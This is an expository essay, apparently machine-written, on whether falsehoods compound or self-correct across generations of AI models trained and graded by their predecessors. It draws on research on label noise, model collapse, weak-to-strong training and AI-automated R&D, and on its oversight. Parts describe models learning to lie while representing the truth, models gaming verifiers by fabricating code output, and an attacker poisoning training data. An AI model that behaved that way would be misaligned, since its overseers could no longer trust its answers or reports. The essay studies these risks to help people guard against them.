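# Whether falsehoods compound or self-correct across generations of AI-supervised models

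## How models supervise their successors, and what it means for errors to compound

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use existing models to help train new ones. An existing model answers questions, and the developer trains the new model on the answers. The existing model may also grade the new model's work, write or clean training text, and do some of the research the developer uses to decide how to build and test the new model. The model whose output shapes the training is the *supervisor*, and the model being trained is its *successor*. A successor can then supervise the next model, and a series of models linked this way is a *lineage*.

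If a supervisor holds a false belief or has a dishonest habit, its successor may pick it up. *Compounding* means that the share or seriousness of falsehoods grows from one generation to the next. *Self-correction* means that the share falls without any new truth reaching the lineage from outside. *Entrenchment* means that a particular falsehood persists because every model that could remove it also holds or rewards it. These outcomes can occur together, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from the possibility that a lineage corrects most of its errors but entrenches a few.

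People worried about compounding errors before models supervised their successors at today's scale. Quintin Pope, summarising a research agenda he developed with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, pointed out that researchers will probably use their most capable model to improve AI, so each model will shape the training of the next. He argued that problems in the first model could grow over successive generations, while people understand the later models less.

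### Five channels

To tell the channels apart, suppose a supervisor answers questions as if veltorin, a fictitious blood-pressure drug, were safe to take with grapefruit juice. The juice actually raises the drug to a dangerous level in the blood, and many web pages warn about this.

The most direct channel is the *pseudo-label*, a model's answer that the developer uses in training as if it were correct. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so a developer with a million unanswered questions may have the supervisor answer them and train the successor to reproduce the answers. Training adjusts the successor's internal numbers to make the supplied answer more probable, whether that answer is true or false. If the question set contains forty wordings of the veltorin question, the supervisor answers "yes, that is safe" to each, and the successor gets forty examples supporting the claim. The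 successor may still not adopt the claim if the warnings appear elsewhere in its training data.

*Grades and preference judgements* shape the successor indirectly. The successor writes its own answers, the supervisor scores them or picks the better of two, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This usually happens late in training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) separates pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, from a second stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. A successor might have learned during pretraining that veltorin and grapefruit juice are a dangerous mixture. It writes one answer with a warning and one without, and the supervisor marks the warning as an error. After enough such comparisons, the successor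 stops giving the warning. The supervisor can therefore pass on the false claim that the mixture is safe through scores alone, without ever stating it.

Supervisors also write training text. Pope mentions Self-Instruct, in which a language model writes its own examples of instructions and responses, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites training data to fit a set of principles. A supervisor might spread the veltorin claim well beyond the question it answers, by stating it confidently and in passing in a diet leaflet for heart patients and in a dialogue between a pharmacist and a customer. When it rewrites human pages to improve them, it might delete the warning, mistaking it for an error. Model-written text can also enter training data without anybody planning it. Pope thought that the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 probably contained text from its predecessor,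 GPT-3, because so many people had used GPT-3.

Filtering training data leaves fewer traces. In Pope's example, a model goes back through the human-written dataset it learned from and removes texts it judges "factually implausible". If the model has a slight bias against a demographic group, it will tend to keep hostile texts about the group and drop favourable ones. The next model then learns from a more biased dataset and becomes more biased. Pope adds that the same loop could amplify any mildly held belief, including a factual one.

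Suppose 100 web pages discuss taking the drug veltorin with grapefruit juice, of which 80 warn against the combination and 20 call it safe. A supervisor that discards half of the warnings and a tenth of the reassurances leaves 40 warnings and 18 reassurances, so warnings fall from 80% of the evidence to 69%. An auditor who searched the dataset for sentences written by a model would find none, because people wrote all the pages and the supervisor only removed some of them.

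The last channel is research on the successor. A supervisor may write the training code, choose experiments, build tests and interpret the results. If it writes the medical exam that the developer uses to decide whether to release the successor, the answer key will list the veltorin combination as safe. Of two candidate versions of the successor, the one with the false belief will score a point higher. An error in this channel also hides errors from the other four, because the test that should have exposed the false claim marks it correct.

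Pope thought changes to data were more worrying than changes to algorithms. He argued that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data, whereas a new architecture or optimiser seems "value neutral", meaning that it does not favour one set of values over another. He also gave the practical reason that language models were already good at curating data but still far from human level at AI research. The practical reason is now dated. The argument about behaviour still looks right for architectures and optimisers, but it does not cover tests and answer keys, which are also research products and can pass a false belief to a successor about as well as a training text can.

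### Mistakes and lies

The same false answer from a supervisor about veltorin can be either a *mistake*, which the model represents internally as true, or a *lie*, which it represents internally as false. Roughly, a model represents a statement as false when the numbers inside it carry the information that the statement is false and its other behaviour draws on that information. For example, a model that lies about veltorin might tell patients that grapefruit juice is fine but leave the juice out whenever it plans breakfast for someone on the drug. Some false outputs are neither mistakes nor lies because the model has no settled representation either way, which is probably often the case when it makes a fluent guess at an obscure date.

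The distinction between mistakes and lies matters because they have different remedies. More evidence can correct a mistake, so a model that is shown the relevant pharmacology may stop making the claim. But a model that is lying may continue however much evidence it sees, because it already knows the truth and something in its training rewarded the false statement. For the same reason, one would expect mistakes to decrease as models become more capable, but it is much less clear that lies would, and a more capable model might simply lie better.

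A mistake can also become a lie as it passes down the lineage. For example, a mistaken supervisor may grade a better-informed successor that represents the combination as dangerous. If the successor loses marks whenever its answer includes a warning, it can learn to write that the combination is safe while still representing it as dangerous. The grading could instead change what the successor represents as true, in which case the mistake stays a mistake. A lie can also become a mistake. A supervisor may lie about veltorin because its own graders preferred reassuring answers, and then write the only texts about the drug that its successor reads, so the successor takes the claim to be true. In both cases, someone who only counted false answers would see no difference between the generations.

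### A simple recursion

Counting false answers is nevertheless a good place to start, since it makes "compounding" precise. Let *e* be the share of a supervisor's answers that are false on some fixed set of questions. Let *c* be the share of those inherited errors that the successor corrects, and *n* the rate of new errors, meaning the share of the supervisor's true answers that the successor gets wrong. The successor's share of false answers, *e′*, is then

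*e′* = *e*(1 − *c*) + *n*(1 − *e*)

The term *e*(1 − *c*) represents the old errors that survive, and *n*(1 − *e*) represents the new ones, which can arise only where the supervisor was right.

In a hypothetical lineage, the first model's share of errors (*e*) is 10%, and each successor gets wrong 2% of what its predecessor got right (*n* = 0.02). If each successor also corrects half of the errors it inherits (*c* = 0.5), 5 percentage points of error survive in the first successor and 2% of the other 90 points adds 1.8, making 6.8%. The share falls to 5.3% in the next generation and eventually settles near 3.8%. If each successor corrects only one inherited error in twenty (*c* = 0.05), 9.5 points survive and the same 1.8 points are added, so the share rises to 11.3% and keeps rising towards 28.6%.

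The share of errors stops changing when *e′* equals *e*. The equation then reduces to *n* = (*n* + *c*)*e*, so *e* = *n*/(*n* + *c*). That is 0.02/0.52, or about 4%, with strong correction and 0.02/0.07, or about 29%, with weak correction. This final share depends only on *c* and *n*, not on the first model's share of errors.

The values of *c* and *n* also determine how quickly the lineage approaches its resting point. The remaining distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − *c* − *n* in each generation. With strong correction the factor is 0.48, so the lineage covers about nine-tenths of the distance in three generations. With weak correction it is 0.93, and covering half the distance takes between nine and ten generations. A developer who compared only neighbouring models during this slow compounding would see rates of 10%, 11.3% and 12.5%, and could easily attribute the differences to test noise.

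With this value of *n*, a successor must correct 18% of the errors it inherits to keep the error rate at 10%, because that offsets the 1.8 points of new error. If it corrects less, the error rate rises. The direction of change also depends on the starting point. A lineage with weak correction that began at 40% would improve to 39.2% in its first step and continue down towards 28.6%. By the definition above, this counts as self-correction if no outside truth is involved, even though the error rate would remain high.

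The recursion is an illustration, not a measured law. It holds *c* and *n* constant, though in a real lineage both would probably vary with the subject, the channel and the generation. It also ignores that one error can lead to others. For example, a model that is wrong about veltorin and grapefruit juice may then derive wrong doses. And it treats all errors as equal, so a lineage would count as improving if its falsehoods became fewer but much more dangerous. New errors can also be deliberate. Pope describes an attacker who prompts ChatGPT to express some opinion and upvotes the reply, hoping OpenAI will train on the exchange.

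Even so, the recursion shows that optimists and pessimists about AI supervision disagree about the size of *c*. Optimists expect it to be high, because successors tend to be more capable than their supervisors and have other evidence to draw on. But successors also learn to match their supervisors' verdicts, so pessimists expect *c* to be low for at least some errors.

### Errors that the lineage cannot see

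The qualifier "at least some" matters because a single average value of *c* can cover very different kinds of error. An error is visible to the lineage if some check made inside it would flag the error. Another model might give a different answer, or the same model might give inconsistent answers when the question is reworded. An error is hidden if it passes every such check, as happens when supervisor and successor both make it and no other model in the lineage flags it. Exposing a hidden error takes external verification, a check whose result does not depend on the answers of any model in the lineage. For veltorin, testing blood samples from volunteers would provide such a check.

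Suppose the first model's 10% of false answers consists of 8 points of visible error and 2 points of hidden error. Each successor corrects half of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones. The rate of new errors is again 0.02, of which 0.015 is visible and 0.005 is hidden. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Generation | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Hidden share of all errors |
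|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00% | 2.00% | 10.00% | 20% |
| 1 | 5.35% | 2.45% | 7.80% | 31% |
| 2 | 4.06% | 2.91% | 6.97% | 42% |
| 3 | 3.42% | 3.38% | 6.80% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.11% | 3.84% | 6.95% | 55% |
| 5 | 2.95% | 4.31% | 7.26% | 59% |

A developer who relies on the lineage's own models to check for errors sees only the errors those models can detect. These fall in every generation, from 8% to just under 3%, but the total falls for three generations and then starts to rise. By generation 3, about half of the remaining errors are ones that no internal check can detect.

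The upturn depends on a steady supply of new hidden errors, which a real lineage may not have. With no new errors, the total would fall from 10% towards 2% and stay there. That would be a large improvement, but almost every remaining falsehood would be hidden, and further rounds of internal checking would achieve nothing. The developer could then learn little from agreement among the models, because they would agree on the veltorin claim as unanimously as on a true one.

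Pope gives a related example from actual training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made a model's final answers more accurate but increased the mistakes in its written reasoning, presumably because the training rewarded the answers. Somebody found those mistakes, so they were not strictly hidden, but a developer who tested only the final answers would have seen only improvement.

### How much of AI development models now do

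How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the work developers have handed over to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. The post proposes tracking three things: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

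The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured, but more than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or higher. The step from collaborating to leading matters because an AI that leads makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

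Anthropic itself used AI supervision to produce its figure. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too steep to be explained by a modest bias in the model that assigned the levels. The exact figure is less trustworthy, because if Claude models share a misconception about what it means to lead a piece of research, a second Claude would not catch it.

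Oversight of the agents also relies heavily on machines. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another system reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company presents this as Claude finding mistakes that its engineers had missed. The result leaves open how many of Claude's own mistakes a Claude reviewer would catch, which is the question that matters for a lineage of models.

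Claude models also grade the work of other Claude models. In one comparison, Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had chosen a poor next step and asked various Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then picked the better of the human's and the model's choices. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. To test the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the exercise on 127 moments when the human choice had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge does not simply favour Claude's suggestions. Because it could see the outcome, the judge also had some evidence beyond the suggestions themselves, which a grader in ordinary training often lacks.

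Models have begun to research AI supervision themselves. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

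METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where false beliefs are easiest to catch.

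Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account of its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety and security report on the model of that name, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says some components have been automated while humans remain involved. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, sounded less reserved in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term often means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously. The News International describes it more loosely, as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models. Read that way, his remark is easier to reconcile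 with the October report.

Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work, while Google's finding concerns speed, and models could lead a quarter of a laboratory's research without making it any faster. The share of the work seems more relevant to how errors pass from one model to the next, because a false answer key does the same damage however long the model took to write it.

Anthropic has said that it does not know whether errors will compound or be corrected. In its June statement, it considers a future in which models build their successors without people, and lists what will happen to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, among the things it is least certain about. Models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not, or wise enough to halt development if they found none. Or the rare misalignment in present models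 could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic gave no probabilities for these outcomes. It added that developers might be unable to build and verify the tools they would need to determine which trend they are on, much as the developer in the table cannot tell generation 5 from further progress.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the statement, made such tools his main request in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. He said that organisations, and probably whole societies in time, must work out how to verify that what AI systems do is correct and matches human intentions. In December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, drew a firmer conclusion from the same uncertainty about alignment: "we must avoid" recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

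## Random and systematic errors in training on a predecessor's output

The recursion above uses a single number, *c*, for the share of inherited errors that a successor corrects. When the successor inherits errors through labels, *c* depends heavily on how those errors are distributed across questions. *Random errors* vary in direction, and nothing about a question predicts them. *Systematic errors* recur in the same direction on a particular kind of question.

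Suppose the supervisor in the veltorin example knows that the mixture is dangerous but errs on each of the forty wordings of the question independently, with a probability of 30%. The successor then trains on roughly 28 warnings and 12 false reassurances. If it treats the forty wordings as one question, training pushes it towards the more common answer, and the chance that at least half of the labels are false is below 1%. Labels that are only 70% accurate will therefore almost always produce a successor that gets the question right. The successor needs no information from outside the lineage to do this, because most of the labels are usually correct and training averages out the errors.

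If the supervisor instead believes that the mixture is safe, all forty labels agree, and the same averaging makes the successor more certain of the falsehood.

Averaging works only if the successor learns what the wordings have in common. Large networks can memorise every label separately, and one that did so could reproduce the 30% error rate exactly. Much of the early evidence on whether this happens in practice came from image recognition.

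### The label-noise dispute

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) gave each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one correct label, then added as many as 100 copies of the image with random labels. With 100 copies, an image of a 7 is labeled "7" about 11 times in 101, because a tenth of the random labels are right by chance, and it is labeled as each other digit about 10 times. A network trained on this data still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every clean one.

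They also skewed the noise so that one wrong label came up more often than the others. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, performance hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. The network needed more clean labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 with 10 noisy labels per clean one and about 10,000 with 50.

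Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a matching limit for noise spread evenly over the wrong answers in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With *K* possible answers and enough data, certain networks approach the best achievable accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the share of wrong labels in the most extreme MNIST experiment, which was about 89%.

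If a network can cope with a hundred random labels for each clean one, a few per cent of random grading errors should reduce its performance only slightly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, argues that human raters' errors are not random. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he describes them as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A network trained to predict the ratings does better if it learns these errors too, so the best predictor is a model of the raters, including what fools them.

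The same argument applies to a model that supervises another model, perhaps with more force. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that no outside noise corrupts the labels in this case. The supervisor's label is a fixed function of the question, so some questions simply get the wrong label every time. (A language model that samples its answers adds some randomness, but its firmly held beliefs will come out the same way in nearly every sample.)

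In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre grants that human ratings have predictable biases but asks why such systematic errors would be catastrophic, since one would expect to lose value only where the ratings are wrong. John Wentworth replies that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations.

The image experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because their label noise never depended on features of the individual image. A wrong label could be more likely for 7s than for other digits, but no more likely for 7s with a bar through the stem than for other 7s. A mistaken supervisor's errors do depend on such features, so Yudkowsky is right that the robustness results do not carry over. But his argument is about a learner that fits the ratings perfectly. Real training stops short of that, and a network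 may learn the truth before it learns the supervisor's errors if the truth is the simpler pattern.

### The same question with graders

More recent experiments have tested the distinction between random and systematic errors on language models that learn from a verifier, which is a program or another model that marks each answer right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

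If a verifier makes random errors, wrongly accepting a share *a* of bad answers and wrongly rejecting a share *b* of good ones, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. If 40% of verdicts are flipped in each direction, this factor is 0.2, so the advantage is a fifth as large, but good answers still score higher on average. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with the grades for 40% of questions flipped reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean grades. But a different model in the same study collapsed at 30%, where the factor is 0.4, so the formula alone does not predict whether training will succeed.

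Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a verifier that graded sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Models trained with a perfect verifier went from about 20% correct to about 90%. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, training slowed but reached nearly the same accuracy, because the models learned to avoid that format.

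Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. Accuracy levelled off at 64% when the verifier passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", but fell to 0.6% when the trigger word was "python". Besides inserting the word, the models learned to write something resembling Python code and make up its output, which conflicts with doing the sum.

Egashira and colleagues also compared a verifier that accepted any answer within some distance of the truth with one that accepted near misses on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, presumably because it pushed them consistently towards overestimates or underestimates. The experiment shows that choosing a supervisor by average accuracy can mean choosing the more harmful one, though the task was narrow and the errors artificial, so the sizes of the effects may not transfer.

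### Repeated self-training

All of this concerns a single step from supervisor to successor. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses many steps in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and learns by estimating the weights. The first model trains on noisy labels. Each later model trains only on fresh inputs labelled by its predecessor.

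There are more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm. Each model therefore keeps the part of its predecessor's weights that affects predictions on its own examples and sets the rest to zero. This discards noise, which is spread over all directions, along with a little of the true signal. If there were at least as many examples as features, each model would copy its predecessor exactly, and accuracy would not change.

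In the simplest version, a single direction among the features carries all the information about the answer. Five quantities then determine the outcome:

- *t* is the round, with *t* = 0 for the model trained on the original labels.
- *r* is the size of the true weight on the informative direction.
- *s* is how much the inputs vary along that direction, where every other direction has a variance of 1.
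- τ is the number of features per training example, minus 1.
- σ² is the variance of the noise in the original labels.

The risk *R*ₜ is the model's average squared error on new inputs, and it is the sum of a systematic part *B*ₜ and a random part *V*ₜ. Writing *k* for *s*/(*s* + τ), the share of the true weight that survives each fit, the formulas are

*B*ₜ = *r*²*s*(1 − *k*ᵗ⁺¹)²

*V*ₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + (τ*r*²/*s*)*k*²ᵗ⁺², starting from *V*₀ = σ²/τ + (τ*r*²/*s*)*k*²

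The systematic error grows because *k* is below 1, so each round leaves less of the true weight. The random error shrinks because each round divides the inherited noise by 1 + τ and adds only a little new error from the particular examples drawn.

Take *r* = 1, *s* = 25, τ = 1 and σ² = 1. Each fit then keeps 25/26 of the true weight, or about 96%, and halves the inherited random error. The rounded results are:

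| Round | Systematic part | Random part | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Two rounds of training on the model's own output reduce the risk by more than 40%. But by round 5 the risk is 1.18, higher than at the start, and it eventually approaches 25, the risk of a model that answers zero to everything.

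Because of the U-shape, improvement in a lineage's early generations is weak evidence about later ones. The benefit also depends on how noisy the original labels were. If σ² is 0.1 instead of 1, there is little noise to remove, and the risk rises in the first round, from 0.17 to 0.24. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeatedly retrained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10. With moderate label noise, the test error fell and then rose, and with heavy noise it kept falling for longer. They also give a way to estimate the best stopping point without a clean test set, but a developer could use it only if they had kept the original noisy examples.

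The systematic part of the risk measures truth that the lineage has lost, whereas a false belief would be a weight on something irrelevant. The same algebra covers both. Suppose the original labels wrongly give a weight of 0.2 to a second direction that varies as much as the first. This adds about 0.92 to the risk in round 0 and still adds 0.68 in round 4, by which time the random part has fallen by almost nine-tenths. The false weight fades at the same slow rate as the true one because the procedure doesn't distinguish between them.

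The linear model leaves out several things that matter for language models. All its generations are equally capable, and none has pretraining knowledge that might contradict the labels. Nobody adds human data or uses an outside check to filter the predictions. Noise enters only at the beginning, whereas a real supervisor can make new mistakes in every generation. Some of these omissions make the model's results too pessimistic and others make them too optimistic, so I would not treat the number of rounds before the upturn as a forecast for any actual lineage.

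*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for a single transfer between two linear models with different features. Its bound on the successor's error has one term for noise inherited from the supervisor, one for the successor's own training error and one for the mismatch between the two models' features. A stronger successor can filter out much of the noise, but this filtering does not reduce the error from the mismatch.

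### When a successor cannot copy a mistake

Successors do correct some of their supervisors' systematic errors. According to Lang and colleagues, this happens when a successor cannot fit its supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

Their formal version relies on neighbouring questions, such as paraphrases of each other. If the successor gives neighbours the same answer, and many mislabelled questions have correctly labelled neighbours, it cannot match the supervisor on the mislabelled questions without contradicting it on those neighbours. The number *c*ₑ measures how closely the two groups are connected. (The paper's symbol is *c*, which already has another meaning here.) For any set containing a sizeable share of the correctly labelled questions, the set's neighbours must include at least *c*ₑ times that share of the mislabelled ones.

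Let α be the supervisor's error rate, assumed to be below one half, and *d* the share of questions on which the successor disagrees with the supervisor. For a successor that always treats neighbours alike, and provided *d* is not too large, the theorem gives

successor's error rate ≤ *d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*ₑ)

If *d* is less than 1.5*c*ₑα, the bound is lower than α and correction is guaranteed. This guarantee therefore requires the successor to follow its supervisor fairly closely and the mistakes to be well surrounded by correct labels.

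Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The successor was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text. Among the negative reviews that received a label, the rule was wrong on 11% and the successor on 4%. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong on 33% and the successor on 35%.

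The condition separates the two cases. For negative reviews, *c*ₑ was about 0.85 and the successor disagreed with the rule 12% of the time, below the threshold of 14%. For positive reviews, *c*ₑ was about 0.50 and the successor disagreed 29% of the time, above the threshold of 25%. The theory predicted which errors would be corrected, but this test used only one dataset and one supervisor, and it estimated *c*ₑ with a heuristic.

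Whether the successor corrects the rule's errors also depends on how it represents the text. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule perfectly, including its errors.

An error about veltorin would meet the condition if the supervisor called the mixture safe only when the question contained a spelling mistake. A successor that treats misspelled and correct versions alike cannot learn this error without also getting the correctly spelled questions wrong, so it will tend to give the warning for both. The error would fail the condition if the supervisor called the mixture safe in every wording. The successor could then learn this one false fact and still agree with the supervisor about every other drug. Correct labels for similar drugs might make the claim look odd, but a capable successor can usually learn an exception.

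With enough labels, a supervisor's random errors average out, but its systematic errors may not. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse supervisors that learn misleading associations, such as between cows and pasture. Cases that break the association, such as a cow in a desert, are a minority of the data. If this minority makes up the same proportion of the supervisor's training data and of the questions it labels for the successor, the successor always does better than the supervisor once it has enough labels. If the proportions differ, the successor may not do better even with unlimited labels, and the successor's advantage shrinks with the square of the difference.

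### Model collapse

Separate research looks at generations of models that learn from each other's text or images. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse* in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and a further paper in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models produce rare events and unusual phrasing less often than these occur in the original data, so each generation learns a little less about them and the output becomes repetitive.

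Sampling alone can cause a rare fact to be lost. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare drug interaction, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the interaction, in which case a successor trained only on those texts cannot recover it.

According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the output of a language model trained with no real data eventually settles on a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 web pages about veltorin call the mixture safe, four-fifths of lineages would end up producing only warnings, and one-fifth would only say the mixture is safe. Averaged over many lineages, the share of false statements would stay at 20%, but each lineage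 would have lost the disagreement between sources that might have led somebody to check.

In the best-known reply, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier experiments had mostly replaced the old data in each generation, whereas people tend to keep it and add to it. In linear regression, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation instead adds an equal batch, the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total when it is added, and its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however many generations follow.

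By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that replacing all real training data with model output is dangerous. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable under such replacement in a simple statistical model, and argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats keeping human text in the training data as the standard remedy. But *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

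Much of the apparent conflict comes from differing definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the usual concern as performance that degrades in every cycle until the model is useless, but its own analysis counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. A lineage that accumulates data can avoid the first kind of collapse and still suffer the second, because its error can be bounded but well above what natural data would have given. So keeping natural data probably prevents runaway decline, but it does not make synthetic text as good as human text.

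### Lost rare cases and false beliefs

Model collapse is mostly a loss of information, and a lineage can lose information without picking up falsehoods. If a successor's training data never mentions taking veltorin with grapefruit juice, its answer to a question about the mixture may be "I don't know." The answer may also be a wrong guess that the mixture is safe, but one good document could be enough to correct that error. If thousands of training texts describe the mixture as safe, the same document would have to outweigh all of them.

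The usual warning signs reflect this focus on loss. Xie and Hu list falling variety in word sequences, growing concentration on frequent words and worse performance on rare subjects. A lineage could pass all these checks while producing the veltorin falsehood in varied prose.

Retaining real data restores rare cases because the original texts still contain them. The effect on false beliefs depends on which texts are kept. In the earlier filtering example, people wrote every page the supervisor kept, but those pages were more reassuring overall than the original set. A developer could therefore meet any target for the share of human data and still pass on the skew. Keeping an unfiltered copy of the original pages would avoid this problem. But retaining the original data only limits how far a lineage drifts from it, so if most of those pages were wrong about veltorin, keeping them would help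 preserve the error.

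## The argument that a stronger successor corrects its supervisor

Keeping the original data cannot remove an error that was there from the start, but a more capable successor might. If each model knows more than the one that trained it, it should recognise some of the falsehoods in its training, and few should survive many generations. That requires four things:

1. The successor knows the truth where its supervisor is wrong.
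2. Training on the supervisor's wrong labels does not overwrite this knowledge.
3. The successor states what it knows, although its training pointed the other way.
4. The corrected answers reach the data that trains the next model.

In the veltorin example, the successor would have to learn from web pages that the mixture is dangerous, still represent it as dangerous after training on forty labels that mark it as safe, include the warning in its answers, and pass the warning on to its own successor.

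The argument can fail even if every premise is true more often than not. A correction lasts only if all four premises hold for it, so their rates multiply. If each holds for 80% of the errors that satisfy the premises before it, the lineage removes 41% of its errors in each generation. At 60% each, it removes only 13%, which is less than the 18% of inherited errors that successors in the earlier hypothetical lineage had to correct to keep the error rate at 10%.

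### Does the successor know more?

Larger models are usually more accurate on average. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested models from the open-weight Qwen3 family on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, and the largest, with 14 billion, answered 79.4% correctly. But the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 1.7-billion one on science questions and on questions about social situations.

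A successor with a higher average may also not know the truth on the questions its supervisor gets wrong. That depends on how much it knows that the supervisor does not. If both learned about veltorin from the same misleading pages, the larger model may have learned the falsehood more thoroughly. The successor is also deliberately weaker than its supervisor when a developer trains a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one.

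### Does training on wrong labels overwrite what it knows?

Much of the research on this question follows an OpenAI experiment. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using small models as stand-ins for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new questions. They then trained a large model on those labels, a method now called *weak-to-strong training*. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They hoped that the large model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, so the labels would only need to draw it out.

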